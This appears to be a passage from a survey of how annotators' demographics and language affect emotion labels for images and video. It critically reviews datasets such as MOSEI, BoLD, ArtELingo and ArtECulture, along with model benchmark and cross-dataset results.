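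Hassan, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Sentiment Analysis from Disaster Images in Social Media*, asked 2,338 people from 98 countries how pictures of disasters such as floods and earthquakes made them feel. Most of the participants were South Asian. Each picture was supposed to have at least five annotators and a majority label, but the team reports 10,010 responses for 4,003 pictures, or about 2.5 each. Unless one response covered two pictures, many majority labels are based on two or three votes. The positive, negative and neutral classes also add up to 3,679 pictures, not 4,003.

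The team's best network matched these labels 92.88% of the time. The annotators were mostly South Asian, and the team did not study how their backgrounds affected the results. A humanitarian organisation using the program in Latin America therefore could not tell from the score how well its labels would match those of viewers there. The regional totals for the whole group also do not show who voted on which picture.

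Details that a dataset leaves out are hard to recover later. If it stores five votes per image without the annotators' backgrounds, researchers cannot tell whether a three-to-two split followed age or country, and they cannot reweight the votes to match a product's users. If it stores only the majority label, they cannot see how the votes were split.

Describing annotators well does not make up for having few of them, however. *EmoNet-Face* (2025) describes its 13 annotators as psychology professionals aged 18 to 44, including people of Hispanic, European, South Asian and Middle Eastern background. Four of them rated each portrait in the part that Hallmen and colleagues re-examined, so one person could represent a whole region. The dataset's builders also told the annotators to follow detailed guidelines and not to rely solely on intuition, which would reduce any cultural differences between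 their ratings.

### Age and gender among American annotators

Ding and colleagues ran the most detailed test of annotators' backgrounds. They took 500 clips from MOSEI, a collection of short YouTube clips of people talking to the camera, and showed each in four versions: text alone, sound alone, silent video and the full clip. Annotators rated the speaker's attitude towards the topic from −3 (highly negative) to 3 (highly positive), so the labels record expressed sentiment. Each person rated 30 items. Of 1,034 people, all in the United States, 886 gave usable answers.

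The first 500 recruits were mostly young white women. For the second half, the team opened the task only to people who were over 30, not female or not white, one restriction at a time. These groups took up the task more slowly, and the final sample was still far from the general population:

| | First recruits | Final sample | US population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 79% | 73% | 50% |
| About 30 or younger | 85% | 67% | 40% |
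| White | 73% | 67% | 62% |

Age and gender had statistically significant but small effects on the ratings. Ratings rose by 0.0045 points per year of age, so a 60-year-old would rate a clip about 0.18 points higher than a 20-year-old on a scale that spans six points. Gender made a difference of 0.066 points (p = 0.037). Ethnicity had no significant effect by itself, although the gender difference varied somewhat between ethnic groups. The effects were similar across the four versions of the clips. Shifts this small change whether a clip counts as positive or negative only when its average rating is close to zero.

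Ding and colleagues also compared each group's average ratings with MOSEI's original labels. The correlation was 0.76 for women and 0.60 for everyone else. Part of this gap arises because women gave about ten ratings per full clip and everyone else fewer than four, which makes the second group's averages noisier. Given how much individuals disagreed, the extra noise alone would lower a correlation of 0.76 to about 0.7. Annotators who were not women also agreed slightly less with one another (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42, against 0.47 for women), and this difference is harder to attribute to group size.

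### How far a model's score moves with the mix of annotators

To see what the mix of annotators does to a model's score, Ding and colleagues reweighted the new ratings. They sorted annotators into 16 groups, eight age bands for women and eight for everyone else, and calculated each clip's label as a weighted average:

label of a clip = sum of (group's weight × group's average rating) ÷ sum of the weights

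Suppose young women rate a clip +1 on average and older men rate it −2. If the two groups count equally, the label is −0.5, which is negative. If young women count three times as much, the label is +0.25, and a model that predicted "negative" is then scored as wrong.

The team then searched by computer for two sets of group weights, one that brought the labels as close as possible to MOSEI's originals and one that took them as far away as possible, with every group keeping at least 1% of the total. A third set came from the US census. The table shows how accurately three models from before 2022, all trained on the original labels, distinguish positive from negative. The last row gives the accuracy of the original labels measured against the new ones.

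| | Closest mix | Census mix | Furthest mix | Original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MulT | 77.8% | 77.0% | 72.9% | 79.1% |
| MAG-BERT | 75.6% | 75.6% | 71.5% | 81.1% |
| MAG-XLNet | 76.6% | 75.4% | 72.9% | 86.1% |
| Original labels | 81.8% | 80.6% | 78.5% | 100% |

MulT's fall from 77.8% to 72.9% is the study's best-known result, but it is the worst case the search was designed to find, and no real company would recruit the furthest mix by accident. The realistic change, from the closest mix to the census mix, lowered MulT's score by 0.8 points (four of the 500 clips) and MAG-XLNet's by 1.2 (six clips), and left MAG-BERT's unchanged.

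Noise probably explains much of the worst case too. Each full clip had about 13 ratings spread over 16 groups, less than one per group. A search for the labels furthest from the originals will tend to favour small groups, because one or two people's ratings stray further from any standard than the average of a dozen. Even the original human labels scored 3.3 points lower on the furthest mix than on the closest, with no model involved. Ding and colleagues read the models' larger falls as a sign of overfitting to properties of the original labels, but MulT's extra loss of 1.6 points amounts to eight clips, which is weak evidence.

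Switching from the old labels to the new ones mattered more than the demographic mix. MAG-XLNet lost 9.5 points when Ding and colleagues scored it on the new labels, even with the weights chosen to match the old ones. Its seven-point lead over the older MulT also disappeared. The new annotators worked on a different site, had not seen the original training videos and rated each clip more often, so the loss has several possible causes besides who they were.

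Scores for single groups support the same conclusion. MulT matched women's labels on 76.8% of clips and everyone else's on 73.2%, a smaller gap than for the original human labels, which matched the two groups' labels on 81.6% and 76.0%. MulT matched annotators aged 30 and over slightly better than younger ones (77.2% against 75.6%), although the older group's share of the annotators would predict the reverse. Its scores for white and non-white annotators were almost equal (76.6% and 76.2%).

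All of this evidence comes from one country and from videos of people giving opinions, where words express much of the sentiment. Evoked emotion may depend more on the viewer's age or gender, as in the Chinese and American ratings of erotic photographs by women.

### Ethnicity in a worldwide group of annotators

A larger and more international group gave a different result for ethnicity. In *ARBEE*, Luo, Ye and colleagues (2018) had 5,650 online workers from over 100 countries label BoLD's film clips. The workers rated each character's valence, arousal and dominance from 1 to 10, and ticked any of 26 emotions that applied.

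Nine clips served as quality checks, so more than 300 people rated each one. Luo and colleagues tested whether the average ratings differed by the annotators' ethnicity, gender or age, counting only differences with a p-value below 0.001. Ratings differed by ethnicity in 13 of 27 tests, and by gender or age in fewer than 8 of 54. The clearest differences were in valence, where average ratings differed by ethnicity for seven of the nine clips. One character's average valence rating was 5.56 among Asian annotators, 4.41 among white annotators and 4.12 among African Americans.

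Asian annotators gave higher valence ratings than the other two groups on all nine check clips. That looks like a response tendency, which recalibration could correct. But nine clips are too few to be sure, and the team chose them because a small trusted group agreed strongly about them. People may disagree more about ordinary clips, and in less regular ways.

Ethnicity is probably a proxy for country in this study. About 1,200 of the annotators described themselves as Asian, and 1,119 annotators lived in India, so most of the Asian group probably lived there. Most of the white and African American annotators probably lived in the United States. This would explain why Ding and colleagues, who recruited only in the United States, found no significant effect of ethnicity. Neither study can separate the effects of ethnicity and country, because neither had large groups of the same ethnicity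 in different countries.

The BoLD team's quality checks may have reduced the differences. First-time annotators had to score above average on an empathy test, which the team introduced partly to admit fewer "exotic" participants, meaning honest people whose answers differ from others'. The software also checked whether an annotator's emotion labels conflicted with their valence ratings, and blocked the annotator for an hour after two conflicts in 20 clips. A character labelled as showing "sensitivity", for example, had to be rated below the midpoint of the valence scale, so an annotator who thinks of sensitivity as a pleasant quality could easily have failed.

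It is unclear whether empathy tests select better annotators. *Subjectivity in Emotional Perception* (Rokoma, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, reviews 30 experiments. The ability to infer other people's emotions was linked to more accurate recognition in two experiments but not in three others, and the tendency to share other people's emotions was linked to accuracy in two but not in two others. More consistently, people who struggle to identify and describe their own emotions also recognised other people's less accurately. Datasets hardly ever record traits like these, so they usually cannot explain why two annotators of the same age, gender and country label an image differently.

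### The same smile on a man and on a woman

The person in the picture can also affect the label. Dataset builders often document the people pictured better than they document the annotators. *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning* (2025) charted the age and gender of the people shown in many face collections and found that adults dominate the large ones gathered from the web.

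Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, tested whether annotators treat men's and women's smiles alike. They used a standard coding system that breaks expressions into single muscle movements and defines a happy face as raised cheeks plus raised lip corners. A program called OpenFace detected the two movements in several face collections. Chen and Joo then compared how often men and women who showed both movements had the label "happy":

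| Collection | Source | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpW | web | 80.1% | 87.0% |
| RAF-DB | web | 80.8% | 90.5% |
| AffectNet, human labels | web | 77.8% | 86.0% |
| AffectNet, model's labels | web | 90.7% | 93.4% |
| KDEF | laboratory | 83.8% | 77.1% |
| Chicago Face Database | laboratory | 88.4% | 89.0% |

Annotators labelled women as happy more often than men, and the gap was statistically significant in all the web collections but in neither of the laboratory ones. They gave the anger label more often to men. The happiness gap was widest in RAF-DB, even though about 40 people labelled each of its pictures, so adding annotators did not remove the bias.

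Chen and Joo think the laboratory sets lack the bias because experts checked them. Another possible reason is that actors in such sets pose a requested expression, so the label largely records the request. The sets are also small. Among people in the Chicago Face Database who raised their lip corners but not their cheeks, 38.3% of men and 48.7% of women were labeled "happy". That gap is as wide as those in the web collections, but there were too few photographs for it to be statistically significant.

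Errors by OpenFace may explain part of the gap. The program detected raised lip corners with about 89% accuracy for both men and women, and Chen and Joo concluded that any remaining difference must come from the labels. But if women in a collection really smile more often, a smile detected on a woman is more likely to be real. The accuracy figures for the 24,600 photographs they checked imply that about 83% of the lip-corner smiles detected on men and 87% of those detected on women were real, assuming that the program missed about as many smiles as it wrongly reported. Perfectly fair annotators would then produce a gap of about four points. The measured gaps for raised lip corners in the human-labelled web collections were between seven and nine points, so these errors could account for up to half. Psychology experiments support attributing the rest to the annotators, since observers rate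 women's faces as happier than men's when the smiles are equally intense.

A model trained on such labels learned the same bias. Chen and Joo trained a network on ExpW and tested it on laboratory faces, where 36.3% of both the men and the women were happy. The network labeled 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men happy, a gap of 5.7 points. They then changed some of the training labels at random, from "happy" to "unhappy" for women and the reverse for men, until men and women with the same combination of muscle movements had the same share of happy labels. A network trained on the altered labels had a gap of 0.5 points. The altered training set also had equal numbers of men and women for each combination, which may explain some of the improvement.

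Altering labels amounts to training on data known to be false, so Chen and Joo also designed a correction that leaves them alone. It adds a second penalty to the usual one for wrong answers. During training, the program takes three faces, two with the same muscle movements (A and B) and one with different movements (C), and compares how far apart they are in the network's internal representation:

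penalty = max(0, distance(A, B)² − distance(A, C)² + margin)

The penalty is zero only if A and B are closer together than A and C by at least the margin. A smiling man and a smiling woman must therefore end up close together, whatever labels annotators gave them. Over five training runs, this reduced the average gap from 5.9 points to 0.6. With a smaller network and less training data, the gap fell from 7.9 points to 2.8. Four existing methods, most designed for unbalanced image collections, left larger gaps, and one increased the gap in the first test.

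The correction depends on an outside measure that is more trustworthy than the labels. Muscle movements can serve as that measure for expressed emotion if the same movements mean the same thing on every face, which critics such as Barrett dispute. The method does not extend to evoked emotion, because neither a landscape nor a viewer's feeling about it has muscle movements to measure.

Chen and Joo also found that annotators tended to label younger people as happy more often, though the size of the difference varied between collections. They found no systematic difference by race, but young and white faces dominate these collections, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Audits of commercial systems address race more directly.

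In a parallel case from text, the correct emotion is known. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) uses 1,001 short descriptions of events, each written by someone recalling a particular emotion. Researchers removed the emotion word from each description and asked five annotators to name the emotion. Of the labels on men's descriptions, 27.8% were wrong, compared with 23.6% on women's. Stereotypes are a less likely cause here than with faces, because many of the descriptions do not reveal the writer's gender. Men may describe emotional events in ways that make the emotion harder to identify.

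### Stereotypes that annotators share

If annotators of every background hold the same stereotype, recruiting a more diverse group will not remove it. Haliburton, Ghebremedhin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Investigating Labeler Bias in Face Annotation for Machine Learning* with 98 annotators, 14 from each of seven ethnic groups, half of them women. Each annotator saw 14 portraits with neutral expressions, one for each combination of ethnicity and sex, and estimated each pictured person's income on a slider from low to high. They also rated the person's warmth, competence, status and competition, meaning how far the person's group seems to compete with the annotator's own. Like emotion labels, these ratings are guesses about a stranger from a face, though none of them is a rating of emotion.

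A year later, the team repeated the study with new participants and portraits in *Uncovering labeler bias in machine learning annotation tasks* (Haliburton, Leusmann and colleagues, 2024). The people in the new portraits had described their own ethnicity, whereas crowd workers had guessed it for the first set, which came from a public collection. The table shows partial eta squared, the share of the variation in a rating that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. A dash marks an effect that was not significant.

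| Rating | 2023: ethnicity of person shown | 2023: ethnicity of annotator | 2024: ethnicity of person shown | 2024: ethnicity of annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.35 | – | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Warmth | 0.04 | – | 0.03 | – |
| Competence | 0.11 | – | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Status | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Competition | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.16 | – |

The ethnicity of the person shown affected every rating in both studies, while the annotator's own ethnicity consistently affected only status ratings. The design makes effects of the portrayed person's ethnicity easier to detect, because every participant rated portraits of all seven groups, while comparisons between annotators rest on 14 people per group. Estimated income also correlated strongly with perceived status (about 0.78 in both studies), so a label that looks like a factual guess may mostly repeat a social judgement.

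Haliburton and colleagues charted the average ratings for each ethnic group but did not test the differences between specific groups, so the studies do not establish which groups annotators rated higher. In the first study, annotators from different groups also differed in which portraits they rated high on every measure except warmth. The second study confirmed this only for competition, so the evidence is stronger for judgements shared across groups than for judgements particular to one group.

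Haliburton and colleagues also tested a task with no obvious room for stereotypes. They asked 210 crowd workers, 30 from each of the seven ethnic groups, to draw boxes around vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in ten street photographs. Accuracy differed between the ethnic groups, but not between men and women. Such a difference could come from equipment, experience with the task or pay relative to local wages. The same factors could affect emotion labels, so a gap between two groups of annotators does not by itself show that they see emotions differently.

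Agreement measures such as Krippendorff's alpha cannot reveal a shared stereotype, and may even rise because of it. If annotators from all seven groups think a woman with a neutral expression looks happier than a man with one, their labels match and the dataset appears reliable. Those labels can still be wrong about expressed emotion, because the woman may not be happy. Labels of evoked emotion can be accurate even when they reflect a stereotype. If viewers everywhere feel uneasy when they see a certain face, "fear" accurately describes what they feel, however unfair it is to the person in the photograph.

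## Image collections labelled separately by language

Few of the studies of annotators and countries produced enough labels to train a model for more than one population. Five projects have collected image labels separately in several languages to train or test models. They obtained the labels in different ways, so a gap between two languages does not mean the same thing in every project.

### Flickr tags in twelve languages

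*Visual Affect Around the World* (Jou, Redi and colleagues, 2015) introduced MVSO, the first large collection of this kind. The team built it from Flickr tags, without asking anyone how a picture made them feel. Speakers of 12 languages supplied words for 24 emotions, and the team searched Flickr for pictures tagged with those words. Software then extracted adjective-noun pairs from the tags, such as "beautiful girl" or "foggy morning". The team downloaded up to 1,000 pictures for each pair, 7.4 million in all.

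The team derived the sentiment labels from the words, using two existing word lists to score each adjective and noun between −1 and 1. One list worked only in English, so the team first machine-translated words from the other languages. If the adjective and noun scores had the same sign, the team added them. If the signs differed, it used the adjective's score alone, so "horrible wedding" is negative. Crowd workers checked only whether each pair was a valid phrase in their language. A photograph of a "foggy morning" therefore counted as negative because of the word "foggy", even if the photographer liked the scene.

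Jou and colleagues trained sentiment models on the pictures from six of the languages and tested each model on all six. Each language's pictures were easiest for its own model. Chinese pictures were generally the hardest for the other models, and the Chinese model did worst on the other languages. The team suspected that Eastern and Western cultures portray sentiment differently. But the pictures, the people who tagged them and the word scores all changed with the language, so the results don't separate covariate shift from concept shift. The Chinese model also relied on a network trained on about 103,000 pictures, compared with 3.2 million for English.

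### The same artworks in English, Chinese and Arabic

*ArtELingo* (Mohamed, Abdelfattah and colleagues, 2022) added Chinese and Arabic labels to ArtEmis, a 2021 collection of English emotion labels for about 80,000 artworks on the website WikiArt. Annotators chose the strongest emotion they felt from Mikels' eight, or "other", and wrote a caption explaining the choice. The team aimed for five annotators per artwork in each language.

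| | English | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 6,377 | 745 | 656 |
| Labels | 429,000 | 426,000 | 369,000 |
| Labels per annotator | 67 | 572 | 563 |
| Main source of annotators | Amazon Mechanical Turk | Baidu, a Chinese internet company | Middle Eastern universities |
| Average share of votes for an artwork's most popular emotion | 47% | 60% | 49% |
| How often a program guessed the label from the caption | 66% | 93% | 56% |

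The average Chinese annotator gave more than eight times as many labels as the average English one, so each person's habits influenced the Chinese labels far more. The last row also suggests that the groups did the task differently. Chinese annotators may have named their feeling more openly in the caption, or reviewers may have been stricter about captions matching labels. Stricter review would make the Chinese labels more consistent for reasons unrelated to how Chinese people react to art.

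Mohamed and colleagues examined the 2,000 artworks on which annotators disagreed most. Landscapes made up 20.6% of the whole collection but only 9.7% of this group, while sketches made up 6.1% of the collection and 10.9% of the group. The share of nudes was almost the same in both (3.0% and 3.2%). The team also trained a program to predict how speakers of each language would label a caption. It often linked Arabic "disgust" with English "amusement", and nudes accounted for about 15% of those cases.

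The artworks are mostly Western. By WikiArt's classification, 79% of its works are by Western artists and about 0.5% by Chinese artists. A Chinese viewer who finds a European religious scene frightening may be reacting to an unfamiliar subject, and ArtELingo has too few Chinese works to test for this by looking at how Western viewers respond to them.

### Nine annotators per language

*No Culture Left Behind* (Mohamed, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the project to 25 more languages, including Hausa, Tamil and Kazakh, using 2,000 of the artworks. About nine annotators per language each labelled hundreds of pictures, so one person who dislikes abstract art could noticeably change a language's results.

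The team compared how often annotators in each language chose each emotion. The languages fell into two groups, a larger one mostly from Africa and a smaller one mostly from Asia. The split could reflect culture, but it also roughly matches the recruitment method. A company called aiXplain recruited the annotators for Turkish and nine South or Southeast Asian languages, while the team recruited those for all ten African languages through personal contacts.

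Some of the quality checks changed the labels directly. The team gave annotators definitions of the positive emotions because cultures don't all agree on what those words mean. Awe, for example, was defined as a response to something "vast, magnificent, or transcendent". Annotators in six languages, including Korean, Turkish and Swahili, still chose "something else" when reviewers thought their captions expressed one of the eight emotions, so the team gave them more training and had them choose again. The definitions and retraining make the labels easier to compare, but they also move them towards an English description of each feeling. Some of the original "something else" answers may have recorded a feeling that wasn't on the list.

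A program trained on the English, Chinese and Arabic captions predicted the correct emotion for 37% of captions in the new languages. Adding 200,000 examples in the original three languages lowered the figure to 35%, while training on the new languages raised it to 66%. The program may have processed languages such as Emakhuwa poorly, so the gain does not measure how differently their speakers feel.

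### Scenarios chosen because models expected a difference

Dai and colleagues wanted CEDAR, the collection that includes the white lanterns, to contain only cases in which cultures differ, and they used AI models to find them. GPT-4.5 turned statements about customs and social life into about 42,000 short scenarios, each with a question about someone's feelings. GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered each question in seven languages. The team kept about 7,000 scenarios for which the models' majority answer changed with the language.

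For the items with images, students searched the web for a suitable picture, or Gemini generated one. GPT-4.5 rewrote the text to leave out what the picture already showed, and the team dropped items for which GPT-4.5 gave the same answer without the picture. The team then chose the items on which model answers varied most, 400 with images and 1,166 without. At least five native speakers per language supplied the final labels, using GPT-4.5 translations that native speakers had checked.

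CEDAR's labels come from people, but model predictions determined which questions those people saw. The dataset therefore can't show how often cultures disagree about ordinary pictures, and it omits any disagreement the models did not predict. Most of its image questions ask how a person in the scene feels, with some background in text, so the labels are closer to expressed emotion than to evoked emotion.

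Dai and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69 to 0.77 for the image part of CEDAR, which is not comparable with the values of about 0.31 in ArtECulture. For CEDAR, two extra annotators per language labelled a sample of 70 image items, and the team compared their answers with the settled majority labels. The ArtECulture values measure agreement between individual annotators, who had no story to guide them.

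The best of the 15 models that took the image part, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched 41.1% of the labels on average across languages. A program that always answered "contentment", the most common label in every language, would have scored 28%. The weakest model, MiniCPM-V-4.5, scored 26.5%. The language of the instructions also made a large difference. Google's Gemma 3 27B matched 30.5% of the Japanese labels when the instructions were in Japanese and 44.1% when they were in English.

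### How ArtECulture got its labels

Chen and colleagues designed ArtECulture to give every image one majority label per language. They first kept only the ArtELingo artworks for which more than half the annotators in each of the three languages agreed on a label. A majority existed for 43% of the artworks among English speakers and 40% among Arabic speakers, and only 4,928 artworks had a majority in each of the three languages.

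Because 77% of these were Western, the team added 2,783 Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Indian and Islamic works from museum collections. They recruited native speakers on Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Three people per language labelled each work, and two more joined if the first three all chose different emotions. The team discarded a third of the new works, leaving 1,864, because the labellers in at least one language still had no majority. The collection has 6,792 artworks, 44% of them non-Western, and 92,062 labels.

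All three languages had a majority for every image, but the majorities seldom matched:

| Majority emotions in the three languages | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The same in all three | 924 | 13.6% |
| The same in two, different in the third | 4,487 | 66.1% |
| Different in all three | 1,381 | 20.3% |

Fleiss' kappa between the three sets of majority labels was 0.088, close to the 0 expected by chance. The labels would have matched more often across languages if the team had compared only sentiment.

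### Whether noise could explain the disagreement

Careless or undecided annotators would create some disagreement between languages even if all the speakers felt the same. One way to estimate how much is to treat the three groups as one population. Two panels from that population should reach the same majority label at least as often as two individuals choose the same emotion, because voting cancels out some individual slips. For example, if 60% of people would choose contentment for a picture and 10% each of four other emotions, two individuals agree 40% of the time, while two panels of five that both reach a majority agree about 91% of the time.

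In ArtECulture, two annotators who share a language agree roughly 45% to 51% of the time, estimated from an alpha of about 0.31 and assuming chance agreement of 20% to 29%. Majority labels from two different languages match on only 35.6% of images, averaged over the three language pairs. If speakers of different languages labelled images the same way, majority labels should match at least as often as two individual annotators agree, but the rate is about ten points lower.

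This comparison overstates agreement within each language, because Chen and colleagues calculated alpha from the same votes that had qualified each picture for the collection. New annotators would agree less often. The small panels are a further problem, since most ArtECulture labels come from three to five people. In the separate MultiEmo-Bench project, Chen and colleagues found that even the votes of 20 annotators correlated at 0.836 with those of 193.

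A trained model allows a check that does not reuse the votes. After training on ArtECulture, the best model matched the majority labels of new pictures 68.5% of the time, averaged over the three languages. If the groups were one population, a single answer per picture would fit all three sets of labels about equally well, and each set would differ from it on 31.5% of pictures. Any two sets would then match on at least 37% of pictures (100 − 31.5 − 31.5). That minimum assumes the two sets never differ from the model on the same picture, which is implausible because some pictures are harder for everyone. If the differences were independent, the sets would match on at least 47%. The observed match rate of 35.6% is below even the minimum, so noise alone is a poor explanation.

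### What else differs between the groups

A real difference between the groups' labels could still have causes other than culture. Nearly three quarters of ArtECulture's images come from ArtELingo, whose English labels came from thousands of online workers and whose Arabic labels came largely from students and their families, so age and education may explain some of the gap. This is less of a problem for the museum works because the team recruited all three groups on the same website.

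Another possible cause is that the emotion words on the forms don't match exactly between languages. Annotators for ArtELingo-28 needed definitions and retraining, which suggests that such mismatches affect labels in practice. The captions might help to tell differences in vocabulary from differences in feeling, since an annotator who chose "awe" may have described something an English speaker would call contentment. However, ArtELingo's reviewers rejected captions that didn't fit the chosen label, which removed some of the evidence.

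Keeping only images with a majority label also affects the comparison, and it could do so in either direction. If half the speakers of every language feel awe at a cathedral and the other half feel contentment, the three populations agree perfectly, but the picture has no majority and is excluded. Removing such pictures makes the groups look more different than they are. But if the team had kept pictures with weak majorities, chance would have decided more of the labels, and fewer would have matched. The 13.6% applies to artworks on which each group had a clear favourite, not to art in general.

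### Scores of 16 models

Chen and colleagues asked 16 multimodal models to name the emotion that each test picture evokes in English, Chinese or Arabic speakers. They wrote the instructions in that group's language. The table shows the percentage of majority labels each one matched for seven of the models.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.20 | 50.81 | 39.62 | 49.88 |
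| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.62 | 51.25 | 39.18 | 49.68 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 58.32 | 51.10 | 36.52 | 48.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.20 | 51.33 | 33.04 | 47.86 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 57.58 | 38.73 | 38.00 | 44.77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.62 | 41.83 | 31.96 | 44.13 |
| Pixtral-12B | 52.72 | 17.08 | 27.69 | 32.50 |

All 16 models did best on the English labels, and all but one did worst on the Arabic ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest overall score, 49.88%. Scores varied much less on English (50% to 59%) than on Chinese (17% to 54%).

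The team then trained the 11 freely available models further on ArtECulture's training pictures. After this fine-tuning, all 11 scored between 65.8% and 68.5% overall, although the largest had several times as many parameters as the smallest. Their similar scores suggest that the labels or the amount of training data limit performance more than the choice of model does. The order of the languages also changed, and every model now scored highest on Chinese, at 74% to 77%. Unpredictable labels therefore can't explain the low Chinese scores before training. Arabic remained the lowest, so its labels may be harder to predict from the picture.

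Fine-tuning made the models' explanations worse. They became generic, and their average length fell from 30.5 words to 15.1. Native speakers preferred Qwen3.6-27B's explanations from before fine-tuning to those from after it in 59% of comparisons for English, 68% for Arabic and 76% for Chinese. Evidently, a model can learn which label a group tends to give without being able to explain that label.

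### A general habit or a reading of the picture

Chen and colleagues also tried to supply the missing cultural knowledge without training the model. They used Gemini 3.5 Flash to list the things shown in each training picture, such as a crane or a full moon. For each thing and each language, they counted how often pictures containing it had each majority emotion:

share of emotion e for a thing = pictures with that thing labelled e ÷ all pictures with that thing

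The most frequent emotion became the entry for that thing in that language, and Gemini wrote reasons for the link. Two other models then predicted the emotion from the reasons alone, and native speakers reviewed every entry that either model got wrong. The resulting knowledge base has 8,439 entries. For a new picture, the model being tested lists the things it detects, and a program looks up the matching entries for the chosen language and adds them to the model's instructions.

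The team tested several versions of this method on Qwen3.6-27B, including one with random entries and one with entries that matched the picture but came from a different language group.

| | English | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 57.58 | 38.73 | 38.00 |
| Told to reason step by step, no entries | 55.67 | 47.57 | 33.28 |
| Random entries | 57.58 | 55.08 | 35.49 |
| Matching entries, wrong language group | 54.93 | 53.61 | 41.68 |
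| Matching entries, right language group | 58.76 | 63.92 | 44.18 |
| Fine-tuned | 67.16 | 76.88 | 61.56 |

Random entries can improve a score only through information that applies to all pictures, such as contentment being a common answer, so their effect roughly measures response tendency. For Chinese, random entries added 16.35 points, and matching entries added another 8.84. About 65% of the gain from the knowledge base therefore looks general, and about 35% looks specific to the picture. Fine-tuning added 38.15 points, so the general part equals about 43% of that gain.

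Without help, the model was 18.85 points worse on Chinese labels than on English ones. Random entries also cut this gap to 2.5 points.

For Arabic, random entries lowered the score by 2.51 points, a change small enough to be due to chance with 679 test pictures. Compared with the unaided score, matching entries raised it by 6.18 points and fine-tuning by 23.56. No part of the Arabic shortfall appears to come from a response tendency that random entries could correct. A simple recalibration might therefore fix much of the Chinese gap, but fixing the Arabic gap would require labels for particular kinds of picture.

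These shares are rough for three reasons. First, the habit that random entries corrected may have been the model's own. When the team wrote its questions about Chinese viewers in English instead of Chinese, the score rose from 38.73% to 49.63% with no entries. Reasoning step by step raised it to 47.57%. The model seems to have had a poor default when working in Chinese, and almost any change to the instructions improved it. If step-by-step reasoning and random entries worked partly by changing that default, as little as 7.5 of the 16.35 points may come from what the model learned about Chinese labels from the entries.

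Fine-tuning also teaches response tendencies, probably better than a handful of random entries can, so the 21.8 points it added beyond random entries are not all specific to the picture. It also raised the English score by 9.58 points, although the models already did best on English. Some of the gain in every language must come from learning features of this collection, such as its art styles, list of emotions and voting rule.

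Chen and colleagues took a Qwen3.6-27B model fine-tuned on ArtECulture and tested it on CEDAR's 400 image items without further training. The last row of the table is calculated from CEDAR's label counts.

| | English | Chinese | Arabic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.50 | 13.75 | 27.75 | 28.67 |
| With the knowledge base | 37.50 | 23.25 | 36.25 | 32.33 |
| Fine-tuned on ArtECulture | 49.75 | 39.25 | 38.50 | 42.50 |
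| Always answering "contentment" | 31.50 | 26.75 | 29.75 | 29.33 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model had learned cultural knowledge that transfers to new kinds of image, but some of the improvement could have a simpler explanation. Before fine-tuning, the model scored slightly lower on average than a program that always answers "contentment", and about half as much as that program on Chinese labels. A model that had learned only to choose contentment more often for Chinese viewers would have gained up to 13 of the 25.5 points that fine-tuning added in Chinese. The remaining 12.5 points or more require the model to distinguish between scenes.

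## Tests of classifiers on another population's images or labels

Training on ArtECulture improved a model's performance on CEDAR, a collection that was not in its training data. Classifiers more often lose accuracy on a new collection. Researchers measure this loss by cross-testing, in which they train a network on each of several collections and test every network on all of them.

*Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems* (Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat, 2026) cross-tested three networks on three sets of face photographs from the web. The table shows how often POSTER++, the strongest network, matched the labels.

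| Trained on | Tested on AffectNet | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on ExpW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 67% | 75% | 54% |
| RAF-DB | 49% | 92% | 52% |
| ExpW | 42% | 77% | 73% |

On the diagonal, the training and test pictures come from the same collection. Networks should be compared within a column, where the test pictures stay the same. The network trained on AffectNet scores 75% on RAF-DB, 17 points below the 92% of the network trained on RAF-DB itself. It scores higher there than on AffectNet (67%) because RAF-DB is easy for every network. On each of the three test sets, the network trained on the same collection beats the other two by between 5 and 26 points.

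Part of the drop in performance comes from how common each emotion is in the training set. ExpW contains many neutral faces, and the network trained on it labelled too many AffectNet faces neutral. It did worst on anger, disgust and fear, which are rare in ExpW. Recalibration could correct some of these errors. It would help less with the network trained on RAF-DB, which often confused surprise with fear on AffectNet. Jamróz and colleagues suspect that each team of labellers had its own conventions.

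### Pictures that evoke emotion

Networks that predict evoked emotion lose at least as much accuracy on another dataset's pictures. In *EmoVerse*, Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained one network on FI and another of the same type on EmoSet. The FI network scored 66.25% on FI's pictures and 47.81% on EmoSet's. The EmoSet network scored 72.92% on EmoSet's pictures and 48.44% on FI's.

Losses of 18 and 25 points are surprising because the two collections use the same eight emotions and the same yes-or-no question, and especially because EmoSet's entry test admitted only people who mostly agreed with FI's labels. But the two teams used different search words, so the pictures and labels could differ even if the annotators would have agreed on the same picture.

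A cross-test also misleads if the same pictures appear in both collections. Guo and colleagues built EmoVerse partly from EmoSet's pictures. A network trained on EmoVerse scored 81.87% on EmoSet, nine points above the network trained on EmoSet itself. They credit the quality of EmoVerse's annotations, but the network had probably seen some of the test pictures during training. Its score of 56.57% on FI is more informative, because FI was not one of EmoVerse's sources. The EmoSet network scored lower on FI, and the network trained on FI scored almost ten points higher.

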